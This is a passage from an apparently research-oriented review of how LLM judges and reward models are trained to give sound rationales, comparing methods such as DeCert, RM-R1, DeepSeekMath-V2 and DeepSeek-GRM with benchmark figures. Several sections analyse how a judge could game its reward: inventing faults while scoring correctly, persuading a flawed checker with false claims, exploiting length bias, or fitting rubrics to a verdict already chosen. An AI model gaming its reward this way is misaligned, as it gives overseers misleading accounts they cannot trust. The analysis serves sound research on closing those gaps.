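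To build training data, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each of about 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked every judgment with a right verdict above every judgment with a wrong one, regardless of rationale. If some verdicts are right and some wrong, the highest- and lowest-ranked judgments form a training pair. If all eight are right, the judgments with the best and worst rationales form the pair, provided their overall scores differ by more than 0.25. The two judgments about the speed of light would qualify. If all eight are wrong, DeCert discards them.

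When all eight of a judge's verdicts are right, the judge learns nothing from a verdict-only reward. Adding a bonus for good reasons in GRPO magnifies even trivial differences in the quality of those reasons. DeCert uses a threshold to exclude these trivial differences. Its judge first imitates the highest-ranked judgments and then trains on about 8,000 pairs with DPO. Both verdicts are right in about 3,000 of these pairs.

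The control judges learned from the same data source by the same methods, but their examples were chosen only by whether the verdict was right. A verdict counts in the JudgeBench figures only if it is right whichever answer comes first.

| Judge | Test | Verdict-only | DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
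| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are consistent but modest: 12 or 13 of the 350 pairs on JudgeBench. Since neither judge was trained with reinforcement learning, the comparison doesn't show how DeCert would compare with the usual verdict-only training with GRPO.

How the three scores are combined seems to matter a great deal. With the geometric mean, the Llama judge was right in both orders on 52.9% of RM-Bench. With an ordinary average, it scored 43.0%, below the 46.7% it scored with no rationale pairs. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this, but a developer shouldn't assume that any reasonable-looking score for rationales will help.

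The rationales also improved. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%, and unsupported claims that an answer was more correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1%. DeCert directly rewards conclusions that follow logically, so the first drop mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The judge also agreed more with annotators' reasons on HelpSteer3-Atomic, which is more independent evidence because DeCert never used those reasons.

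### What the scores miss

Sun and colleagues also tested the scores themselves by making controlled edits to 2,000 judgments. The table shows how often each score fell by more than 0.05 after a harmful edit.

| Edit | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
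| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The three scores measure different things, and the combined score catches most inventions and reversals but misses a third of the omissions. It also falls after some harmless edits, in 16.5% of cases when the researchers added a true point in favour of the losing answer and in 20.5% when they added true but irrelevant details. A judge trained on this score may therefore learn to leave out some honest concessions.

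One reason for the weakness on omissions is that the model's list of important issues is incomplete. On 500 examples with issues marked by people, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of those issues, and GPT-4o found 30%. Only 32% of the issues GPT-4o-mini listed were ones people had marked. Sun and colleagues fairly conclude that the cheaper model is a practical substitute for the more expensive one, but both miss about seven issues in ten. The coverage score also still relies on a kind of reference, because it replaces the annotators' reasons with a list written by a model.

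### Changing an answer to see whether the rationale changes

A judge could write plausible reasons without reading the answers closely. To test for this, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 pairs and made a small edit to one answer that changed an important issue. In the Apollo 11 example, they might correct B so that Collins stays in orbit. If the judge's rationale still lists the Collins error, it contains a stale claim.

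| Judge | Rationales that updated the point, before → after | Rationales that repeated a stale claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% → 88.9% | 34.0% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% → 93.4% | 30.5% → 7.3% |

Qwen's two starting figures add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales must have both updated the point and repeated the old claim.

This is good evidence that the trained judges' rationales depend on the answers, but not that the verdicts depend on the rationales. A judge could choose the longer answer immediately, then read both answers carefully to find true things to say in favour of its choice. Its rationale would change with every edit to the answers, but its verdict would still be based on length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses "do not establish that these rationales faithfully reflect the model's latent decision process". Showing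 that they do would require editing the rationale or the thinking trace while leaving the answers unchanged.

### Agreeing with itself

A simpler check ignores the content of the rationale. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that is rewarded only if it picks the right answer in both orders of presentation, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first gets nothing. The table compares this version with one that also saw both orders in training but was rewarded for each right verdict separately. Both have 8 billion parameters and were tested on PPE Correctness.

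| | Separate rewards | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original order | 59.2% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy, reversed order | 58.4% | 58.2% |
| Right in both orders | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| Wrong in both orders | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The last row follows from the other three. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but barely changed its accuracy in either order. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose more than the share it got right in both.

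A judge can easily pass this check by using a consistent shortcut. If it always picks the longer answer and this matches the label on 75% of pairs, it earns the stricter reward on 75% of pairs. A judge that reasons carefully and is right 80% of the time in each order, but makes its mistakes independently, earns the reward on only $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of pairs. Real mistakes in the two orders overlap, so the penalty would usually be smaller, but the reward can still favour a steady bias over better reasoning that varies. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did.

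Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately and so can't be influenced by order. It scored the right answer higher on 53.8% of the same test and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%. Scoring answers separately is a better way to remove position bias, but a pointwise judge can still favor longer answers.

*ConsistRM* (2026) checks critiques for consistency by turning several critiques of the same pair into vectors that represent their meaning and rewarding those most similar to the others. If seven critiques call A "clearer" and one mentions the error about Collins, that one is the least likely to be rewarded. Rewarding similarity may make a judge's output more stable, but similarity can't show whether the critiques share an insight or only a habit.

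### Penalising invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with false reasons more directly. Their model, which they call a verifier, checks a single mathematical proof. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. At first, its reward depended on the format and on how close its score $s'$ was to an expert's score $s$:

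$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

The verifier's training had the same gap as verdict-only training of judges. On a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and making up the fault it reported.

To close the gap, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses. Did the faults exist, and did they justify the score? Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier, and then multiplied its grade into the reward:

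$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. Before the meta-verifier was added, a verifier that gave the proof 0.5 but flagged a valid step as wrong earned a reward of 1. Now it earns 0 if the meta-verifier detects the mistake. A verifier that misses the gap and gives the proof a 1 can earn a reward of at most 0.5. Rewarding accurate scores therefore discourages verifiers from missing faults, while the meta-verifier discourages them from inventing faults.

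On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier that gave the 0.96 also supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. A second round of expert grading would have shown how large that part was.

Shao and colleagues observe that confirming a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding one. That is probably why the method works, and it should carry over to factual claims about two answers. For example, anyone can check whether B omits Aldrin by reading B. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends the method to models that check images, using a meta-verifier to assess the model's explanation for rejecting an image. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof checker similarly, but its meta-verifier needs a reference because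 it compares the analysis with an expert's.

### Confidence and self-assessment

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, use the judge's own probabilities to select good reasoning. They sample several judgments of a pair, discard those with the wrong verdict and score the rest by

$$R^\star=\Big(\text{mean probability of the reasoning's tokens}\Big)\times\Big(\text{mean probability of the verdict's tokens}\Big)$$

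The best-scoring judgment becomes a training example. The paper's theory is that speculative or confused reasoning contains many improbable tokens. In its illustration, two judgments with the right verdict score $0.63\times0.99=0.62$ and $0.66\times0.99=0.65$. By the time a judge reaches its verdict, it assigns that verdict a probability near 1, so the score mostly reflects how predictable the wording of the reasoning is. "A is clear and well organised" could easily score higher than a precise remark about Collins.

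Chen and colleagues compared this selection with choosing at random among judgments with correct verdicts. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.1% for a Llama model and by 0.8 points for each of two Qwen models. On about 3,000 pairs, a difference of 0.8 points is close to sampling error, though they call the improvement significant. They didn't test whether the selected reasoning was more often true.

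*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to compare both answers and its own analyses of them. When used as a judge, the model writes eight judgments and picks the most confident as an anchor. It then compares the other seven with the anchor and takes a vote among those it rates above the anchor.

The training data for comparing analyses comes from verdicts alone. In each pair, the analysis that led to the right verdict counts as better, even if it was a lucky guess with bad reasons. The model never has to choose between two analyses that reach the right verdict for different reasons, which is the case DeCert was designed for. The model could do well by working out the right verdict itself and preferring the analysis that argues for it.

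The results are compatible with that explanation. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, adding 3,400 comparisons of analyses to 13,700 ordinary pairs raised average accuracy on two tests from 77.6% to 80.3%. Adding 3,400 more ordinary pairs instead of the comparisons raised it to 79.1%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data. When Qin and colleagues replaced the model's choice of analyses with a random choice, the full method's accuracy fell by one point.

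*DeepSeekMath-V2* gives another reason to be cautious about self-assessment. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

### Does the critique help anyone?

A critique can also be rewarded for helping to improve an answer. The idea predates most generative judges. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared the revisions a model wrote after seeing a critique with those it wrote without one. *RefCritic* (2025) used such improvements in training, with one reward for correctly judging a mathematical solution and another for feedback that led to a better one. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewarded critiques only when a judge preferred the resulting revisions, without assessing the critiques directly.

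The reward doesn't require a definition of a good critique, but it credits the critique for anything the reviser does. If the critique falsely says that B omits Aldrin, a capable reviser might reread B and correct the mistake about Collins, which would earn the false critique a high reward. If the judge of the revisions favors longer answers, "add more detail" will also earn a high reward. The reward is also noisy, because the method samples only five revisions per critique, which its authors acknowledge may be too few. If usefulness is the share of revisions that beat the original, its standard error can be as high as 22 percentage points.

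*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tries to connect the critique to the improvement. It compares three rewards: the quality of the critique alone, the improvement in the answer alone, and a joint score. For the joint score, a model reads the original answer, the critique and the revision, then checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that part of the answer improved. The false remark about Aldrin should fail this test if the model recognizes that Aldrin was there.

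### Who checks the checker?

Most of these methods depend on a language model that can recognise bad reasoning. Mittal and Arike measured this ability in *C²-Faith*. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a model replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three models then looked for the flaw, either by judging the altered step given the steps before it or by reading the whole solution. Mittal and Arike also gave them the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

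| Checker | Single step: flaws found | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: flaws found | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The high detection rates come with many false alarms. Suppose a fifth of a judge's rationales are flawed and a checker does as well on rationales as o4-mini did on whole solutions. The checker would reject 51% of the rationales, and only 37% of those rejected would be flawed.

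Like lucky verdicts, such errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies the signal by the share of flaws found minus the false alarm rate. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the work is good or bad. On single steps, the multiplier is 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. On whole solutions, it is 0.54 for o4-mini and 0.34 for GPT-4.1.

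Checking claims one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The median solution in *C²-Faith* has 13 steps. If o4-mini checked each step separately and its false alarms were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on 76% of correct solutions. DeCert has the same drawback because it treats a criterion as only as sound as its weakest claim, which may teach a judge to make fewer claims.

The errors also follow a pattern. o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the flaws when a number or an operator had changed, but 81% when the step had been moderately reworded (only 37 cases). The flaws it missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols. When it wrongly accepted a step, it used phrases such as "directly follows" instead of checking the step against what came before. Rationales about chat answers are nearly all prose, and a judge in training could learn to write the kind of false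 claim that its checker misses. To that extent, it would be rewarded for persuading the checker.

Omissions are even harder to detect. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the three models still gave the solutions average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see what was missing. DeCert was also weakest at detecting missing issues, so a reward from any of these checkers would probably discourage false statements more than it would encourage complete rationales. All three models date from 2025 and were tested on mathematics, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a current model would check preference rationales.

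### Which properties do the checks test?

A rationale may persuade, be sound, give the reasons people give, imply its verdict or be load-bearing. The checks cover these properties unevenly.

| Check | Property it tests |
|---|---|
| DeCert: soundness | sound |
| DeCert: coverage | gives the reasons a model considers important, which may differ from people's |
| DeCert: decision support | implies its verdict |
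| Editing an answer | sound, on the point that changed |
| Right verdict in both orders | none; it concerns only the verdicts |
| Similarity to the judge's other critiques | none; it concerns how typical the critique is |
| Meta-verifier for proofs | sound, and implies its score |
| Probability of the reasoning | none; it concerns how predictable the wording is |
| Comparing one's own analyses | none directly; the training labels come from verdicts |
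| Usefulness for revision | none directly, though sound remarks are more likely to help |

No check in the table tests whether the verdict depends on the stated reasoning. The evidence-first protocol comes closer, because it calculates the verdict from the judge's scores. DeCert's formula for decision support could do the same if a program used it to choose the verdict instead of grading one. The verdict would then depend on the judge's stated conclusions about each criterion, and a reader could change it by correcting one of them. But the verdict would also depend on the fixed weights, and in the coding example it would favor the program that crashes.

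## Is it better to copy a stronger model's critiques or to learn by reinforcement?

Judges that first copied a stronger model's critiques and then learned by reinforcement have usually been more accurate than judges that only copied. Copying helps most when a model rarely writes good critiques on its own. It doesn't solve the problem of unsupervised reasons, because developers usually select the critiques based on their verdicts or get them from a model that was shown the label.

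### How a judge learns by copying

Distillation trains a model, the student, to reproduce text from a stronger model, the teacher. The teacher writes a critique and a verdict for each preference pair, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens. With $q$ for the prompt and its two answers and $c_1,\dots,c_T$ for the teacher's tokens, the student minimises

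$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(c_t\mid q,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

Prometheus and Auto-J, two open judges from 2023, learned by imitating GPT-4's critiques. Developers could use them as a cheap alternative to calling GPT-4 for every evaluation.

Unlike a verdict-only reward, this loss depends on the whole rationale. But it measures how well the student predicts the teacher's text, most of which is ordinary wording. Suppose a critique of the Apollo 11 answers has 190 routine tokens and one decisive one, the name "Collins". Raising the student's probability for each routine token from 80% to 90% lowers the loss by 22.4 in total, while raising it for "Collins" from 5% to 90% lowers the loss by 2.9. Learning how the teacher writes therefore reduces the loss nearly eight times as much as learning to spot the error. The student also never practises on its own mistakes, because during training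 it continues only the teacher's text.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, adds that a model trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrator.

### RM-R1's two stages

Chen and colleagues used both methods to build RM-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote critiques of about 8,700 pairs, 12% of the training data. Roughly a quarter of these critiques reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. For each of those pairs, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, Claude's failed critique and the correct label, and o3 wrote a new critique that ended in the right verdict. The student model learned to copy the combined critiques in one pass, then trained with GRPO on another 64,000 pairs, with a reward that depended only on the verdict.

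The table compares versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge. RMB is a benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 scenarios.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying labels for the small set | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Copying critiques for the small set | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Copying labels for all the data | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Copying critiques, then labels | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
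| Copying critiques, then reinforcement (RM-R1) | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

A judge trained to copy critiques scored five points higher on RMB than one trained to copy bare labels for the same small set of pairs, but only 0.2 points higher on RewardBench. Reinforcement then added 1.0 to 2.8 points. Training the distilled judge on bare labels instead of by reinforcement lowered its RMB score from 72.0% to 65.4%, probably because it stopped reasoning before its verdicts.

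Chen and colleagues also trained the same starting model by reinforcement alone. With RM-R1's prompt, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for RM-R1. They conclude that reinforcement alone is insufficient, but the 0.6-point gap is about the size of the sampling error. The model trained only by reinforcement did slightly better than RM-R1 on reasoning questions (96.3% against 95.2%). Copying mattered more in ordinary chat, where reinforcement alone lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 92.3%, while RM-R1 scored 95.3%.

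A stronger argument for copying first is that it made training more stable. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement alone wrote steadily longer critiques, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When reinforcement followed copying, the reward rose smoothly.

### Why copied critiques can still be unsound

Many developers keep a teacher's critique only if its verdict matches the label. Qian and colleagues had a panel of models discuss pairs from a set of 20,000 human comparisons and kept about 8,500 transcripts that reached the human verdict. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) likewise fine-tunes on reasoning that ended in the right choice. Like reinforcement on verdicts alone, this filter tests only the verdict, but it does so before training. Suppose 80% of a teacher's critiques are sound and reach the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other 20% are unsound and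 reach it 60% of the time. The filter would lower the share of unsound critiques only from 20% to 14%.

The filter also removes the pairs that were difficult for the teacher. Suppose the teacher is right on 75% of pairs, and picking the longer answer matches the label on 85% of those pairs but only 45% of the rest. This shortcut fails on 25% of all pairs but only 15% of the filtered set, so training on the filtered set does less to discourage it. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this and use it to explain why reinforcement should follow distillation. Their proof covers only verdicts and assumes the labels are always right, so it doesn't show that reinforcement improves the stated reasons.

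Their own data largely avoids this bias, because they had o3 rewrite the failed critiques instead of discarding them. But o3 had the label when it rewrote them, so the rewritten critiques are post hoc justifications. They were also concentrated in harder chat examples, where a label may reflect taste or a mistake. If the label is wrong, o3 has to justify the worse answer, and the student copies that justification.

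A label helps the teacher less than the reference solutions that Zhang and colleagues used, which let the model compare the steps. In the Apollo 11 example, the label indicates only that A is better. The teacher might then check B more closely and find the error about Collins, or it might praise A's brevity.

Even if the teacher writes its critiques post hoc, the student's reasons could still determine its verdict, because the student doesn't see the label and writes its reasons first. But a teacher that knows the winner can argue for it from the first sentence, and a student that copies this habit has to pick a side before comparing the answers.

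The student may also learn to write critiques that look careful without checking the answers carefully. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained only by reinforcement prefers answer A because it is comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 puts accuracy first and correctly chooses B, and Chen and colleagues credit distillation for the better criteria. But RM-R1 objects to A partly because vision loss is "not typical" of the disease, although eye damage is a well-known complication. It also calls B's list more representative, although B omits two common symptoms, jaundice and swollen hands and feet, and includes dark patches of skin, which are not a common symptom. RM-R1's critique is much more specific than the other judge's, but a reader would have to check it just as carefully.

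Qian and colleagues tried to show that their judge, which writes out a discussion among several imaginary speakers, does more than copy a format. They report that 91.0% of the speakers' vote changes were constructive on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, well above the 50% they would expect by chance. But the judge's overall accuracy on those benchmarks was similar, at 91.3% and 87.5%, so discussions with vote changes may have led to right answers no more often than other discussions did. We would expect this if the judge wrote the discussion to fit a verdict it had already reached.

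### Three judges with different training

Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness in three judges with 32 billion parameters. Their label accuracy on HelpSteer3 was similar, between 73.2% and 75.1%.

| Judge | Training before reinforcement | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | copied critiques of 8,700 preference pairs | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
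| RM-R1-DS-32B | copied 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, with no separate stage for critiques | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RRM-32B | no example reasoning for judging | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The judge that copied critiques of preference pairs gave the expected reasons most often on all three tests. RRM-32B, whose policy later collapsed, gave them least often. The two RM-R1 judges make a fairer comparison because they had the same reward and drew on the same preference data. Their results suggest that a few thousand examples of judging improved the rationales more than a great many examples of general reasoning did.

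But the two RM-R1 judges also had different starting models and prompts. The Qwen version's prompt asks for criteria and quotations, while the DeepSeek version's asks only for an evaluation and a verdict. A judge that has to discuss each answer in detail is more likely to mention the decisive reason, whatever its training. RRM-32B also differs in its training data. Lai and colleagues didn't test the Qwen model as it was before distillation, so we can't tell whether copying lowered its spurious correctness.

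Copying critiques also wasn't the most effective way to get the expected reasons. Lai and colleagues' own judge, with only 14 billion parameters, had a spurious correctness of 29.2% on HelpSteer3 after reinforcement learning that rewarded matching reasons. (Gemini 3 Pro wrote both its training references and the test references, which gave it an advantage.)

### Copying and reinforcement on the same data

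Li and colleagues trained judges to copy human critiques instead of a teacher model's. They also trained judges by reinforcement on the same 12,000 pairs, using the average-precision reward for matching the annotators' reasons. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

| Training | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Copying human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
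| Reinforcement for right verdicts and matching reasons | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Reinforcement for right verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |

Both judges became more accurate when they were rewarded for giving reasons like the annotators' than when they copied the annotators' words. Copying lowered Qwen's score on RewardBench 2 by six points but raised Gemma's by almost nine, so copying human critiques isn't always harmful. One explanation for Qwen's decline is that annotators write down their conclusions without the working that led to them, so a model that copies them may stop doing the working. The run in the last row used five times as many pairs, so it can't be compared directly with copying.

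Qian and colleagues compared several kinds of text for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge to copy:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Copying labels | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Copying one model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Copying panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Copying panel discussions, then reinforcement | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Copying a single model's reasoning beat copying labels by only 0.3 and 1.4 points on these two benchmarks, almost the same as RM-R1's gains. The panel discussions helped far more on RM-Bench. Reinforcement helped further, but only with the right reward. With ordinary GRPO and fixed weights for the four parts of the reward, RewardBench accuracy was 87.5%, two points below the judge that had only copied. Qian and colleagues don't report results for a judge trained by reinforcement without copying first.

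They do observe that other teams' judges trained only by reinforcement did worse than judges of similar size that had also learned by copying. Of two 7-billion-parameter judges, JudgeLRM scored 76.3% on RewardBench and CompassJudger-2 scored 89.2%. Think-J, a 32-billion-parameter judge that learned an initial style of reasoning before reinforcement, scored 90.5%. But the only reinforcement-only judges in the comparison were two versions of JudgeLRM, which learned from GPT-4's scores, so the training data could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gained five points on RewardBench from reinforcement alone.

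JudgeLRM's results favour reinforcement for harder problems. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports that JudgeLRM found imitation helped less in domains that require more reasoning.

### When to use each method

Copying helps most when a model seldom reasons well about preference pairs, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes. RM-R1's training samples a group of seven judgments for each pair. If each judgment has a 1% chance of being sound, only about 7% of groups will contain a sound one. If copying raises that chance to 30%, the share of such groups rises to about 92%. Chen and colleagues note that weaker models trained by reinforcement alone often never discover good criteria for chat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, also reports that distillation often beats direct reinforcement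 learning for small models.

Reinforcement without copied critiques makes more sense when the starting model already reasons well and the labels can be checked. The DeepSeek version of RM-R1, trained without copied critiques, scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, against 80.2% for the Qwen version. On RMB, which contains more everyday requests, it scored lower than the Qwen version, 69.8% against 73.0%.

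Many recipes combine the methods because copying gives the judge a usable way of reasoning and reinforcement then trains it on its own mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' study of policies that exploit their judge, reasoning judges were effective only if they had first learned from the stronger judge's reasoning. However, if the second stage rewards only verdicts, the judge's reasons are no longer supervised. In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues penalized the judge for moving away from the distilled model, but with a weight of only 0.001. They didn't measure the quality of the rationales before and after this stage, so we don't know how much the judge retained of what it learned from its teacher.

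Developers could check the teacher's claims before the student copies them, then keep rewarding sound reasons during reinforcement. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes using written feedback on preference pairs to make the judge its own teacher. But feedback that explains why one answer won also reveals which answer won, so the judge could again be training on justifications of a known label.

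## Do principles and rubrics that a judge writes for itself constrain its verdict?

Principles and rubrics constrain the verdict only loosely if the judge writes them after reading both answers. It can then choose criteria, or weights for them, that suit the answer it already favours, and a verdict-only reward doesn't discourage this. Writing the criteria before seeing the answers prevents this, but the judge can still misapply them. In experiments, written criteria have made some judges more accurate, and swapping one set for another has changed some verdicts.

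### How DeepSeek-GRM writes and applies principles

DeepSeek-GRM's prompt contains four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance. After reading the question and the answers, the judge adds its own principles, which are criteria specific to the question, with percentage weights. For example, when a user asked for an exam review of neuroscience with analogies, the judge gave 30% each to the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject, and 20% each to clarity and appeal. It then writes a critique of the answers and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

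Liu and colleagues trained the judge, DeepSeek-GRM, in two stages. In the first, an existing model wrote principles, critiques and scores three times for each training example. The researchers discarded outputs whose scores disagreed with the label, and dropped examples as too easy if all three outputs were right. They also collected one output per example from a model that had been shown which answer was best. Critiques written with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning questions. They then trained DeepSeek-GRM to imitate the remaining outputs, along with about a million examples of general instructions.

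The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge assessed each example four times and was rewarded only when it gave the best answer the highest score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the format intact. The reward did not measure whether the principles were sensible or whether the scores followed from them.

After training, the judge can assess the same answers several times and add up the scores. In one case, two JavaScript programs differ in a single formula, and only the second program is right. The judge's first assessment found a mistake in both and scored each 8. The second assessment scored them 5 and 9, and the third 7 and 10, so the second program won by 27 to 20. A separate model can also discard the half of the assessments it rates least likely to have reached the right verdict. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 67.9% with one assessment,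 71.0% with 32, and 72.8% with 32 filtered this way.

Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated assessment helps because each set of principles adds another perspective. In the JavaScript case, however, all three assessments gave correctness a weight of 40%. The judge did better in the second and third because it read the correct program properly. In two of the three assessments, it also based its final scores on the four general criteria from its prompt instead of the weighted criteria it had just written.

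### What do the criteria add?

With a single assessment and no random sampling, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% on the four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. The difference was four points on RewardBench and about two on each of the others. Voting over eight assessments raised accuracy by 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without them, so most of the benefit of voting doesn't seem to depend on varied principles.

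RM-R1 prompts the judge to classify each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), justifies the criteria and weights, and then compares the answers. The judge can see both answers throughout.

Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics by using reinforcement learning to train the same 32-billion-parameter model with different prompts. Asking for a rubric raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.1%. This average gain of 0.6 points is close to sampling error. Accuracy rose about one point on hard chat and safety questions and half a point on ordinary chat, but fell slightly on reasoning. Classifying the questions added another 0.7 points, mainly on reasoning questions, for which the judge doesn't write a rubric.

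Both experiments compare judging with criteria to judging without them, so they don't separate the effect of the criteria's content from the effect of writing more before the verdict. A useful control would give the judge criteria written for an unrelated question, much as Mendi and Bent replaced a model's reasoning with neutral filler.

### The same pair with two sets of weights

In Chen and colleagues' example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 assigned weights of 40% to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness. Answer A listed eleven symptoms without explanation, while answer B listed seven and explained them. The judge didn't score each criterion separately, so the scores below are invented.

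| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | RM-R1's weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 | 8 | 40% | 30% |
| Comprehensiveness | 9 | 6 | 30% | 40% |
| Clarity | 6 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted total** | | | **A 7.2, B 7.4** | **A 7.4, B 7.2** |

B wins under RM-R1's weights, and A wins under the alternative weights. Either choice of weights is easy to defend, because false medical information can do harm, but so can leaving out a symptom that should send someone to a doctor. The judge could therefore keep its description of each answer the same and reach either verdict by changing the weights.

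Write $s_k^A$ and $s_k^B$ for the two scores on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight. B wins if

$$\sum_k w_k\,(s_k^B-s_k^A)>0$$

If each answer is ahead on at least one criterion, a judge that freely chooses its own weights can favour either answer by putting nearly all the weight on a criterion where that answer is ahead. In practice the weights also have to look reasonable, which narrows the judge's choice. But when the totals are as close as these, moving ten percentage points of weight from one criterion to another is enough to change the verdict.

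DeCert avoids this problem by fixing the weights in advance for each kind of task, but this sometimes gives a fatal fault too little weight.

### Criteria chosen to fit a verdict

People do this too. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess male and female applicants for jobs associated with one sex. Participants redefined the job's requirements to match whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured sex had. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

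A verdict-only reward doesn't discourage a judge from writing a rubric to fit a verdict it has already reached, because it favours any rubric that tends to lead to the labelled verdict. The judge gets the same reward for such a rubric whether it worked out that accuracy matters most in a medical question or recognised the likely winner and listed that answer's strengths.

At test time there is no label, so a judge with the second habit would fit its criteria to its own first impression. The verdict would be right whenever the impression was, but the rubric would provide no check on that impression. A reader who sees "Accuracy 40%" can't tell whether the judge would have given accuracy the same weight if the other answer had been more accurate.

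Both judges also learned from some criteria written by a model that had been given the winner. These criteria were in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted outputs and in the critiques that o3 rewrote for RM-R1. In those critiques, o3 could choose the rubric and weights, as well as the arguments, to suit the answer that had to win.

### Writing the rubric before seeing the answers

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a system that divides the work between two models with 8 billion parameters each. A rubric writer sees only the prompt and lists criteria, marking each as a hard rule (something the user explicitly asked for) or a principle (a general standard of quality). A judge then reads the rubric and both answers, picks out the most important rule it can check objectively, assesses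 both answers on every criterion and names the winner.

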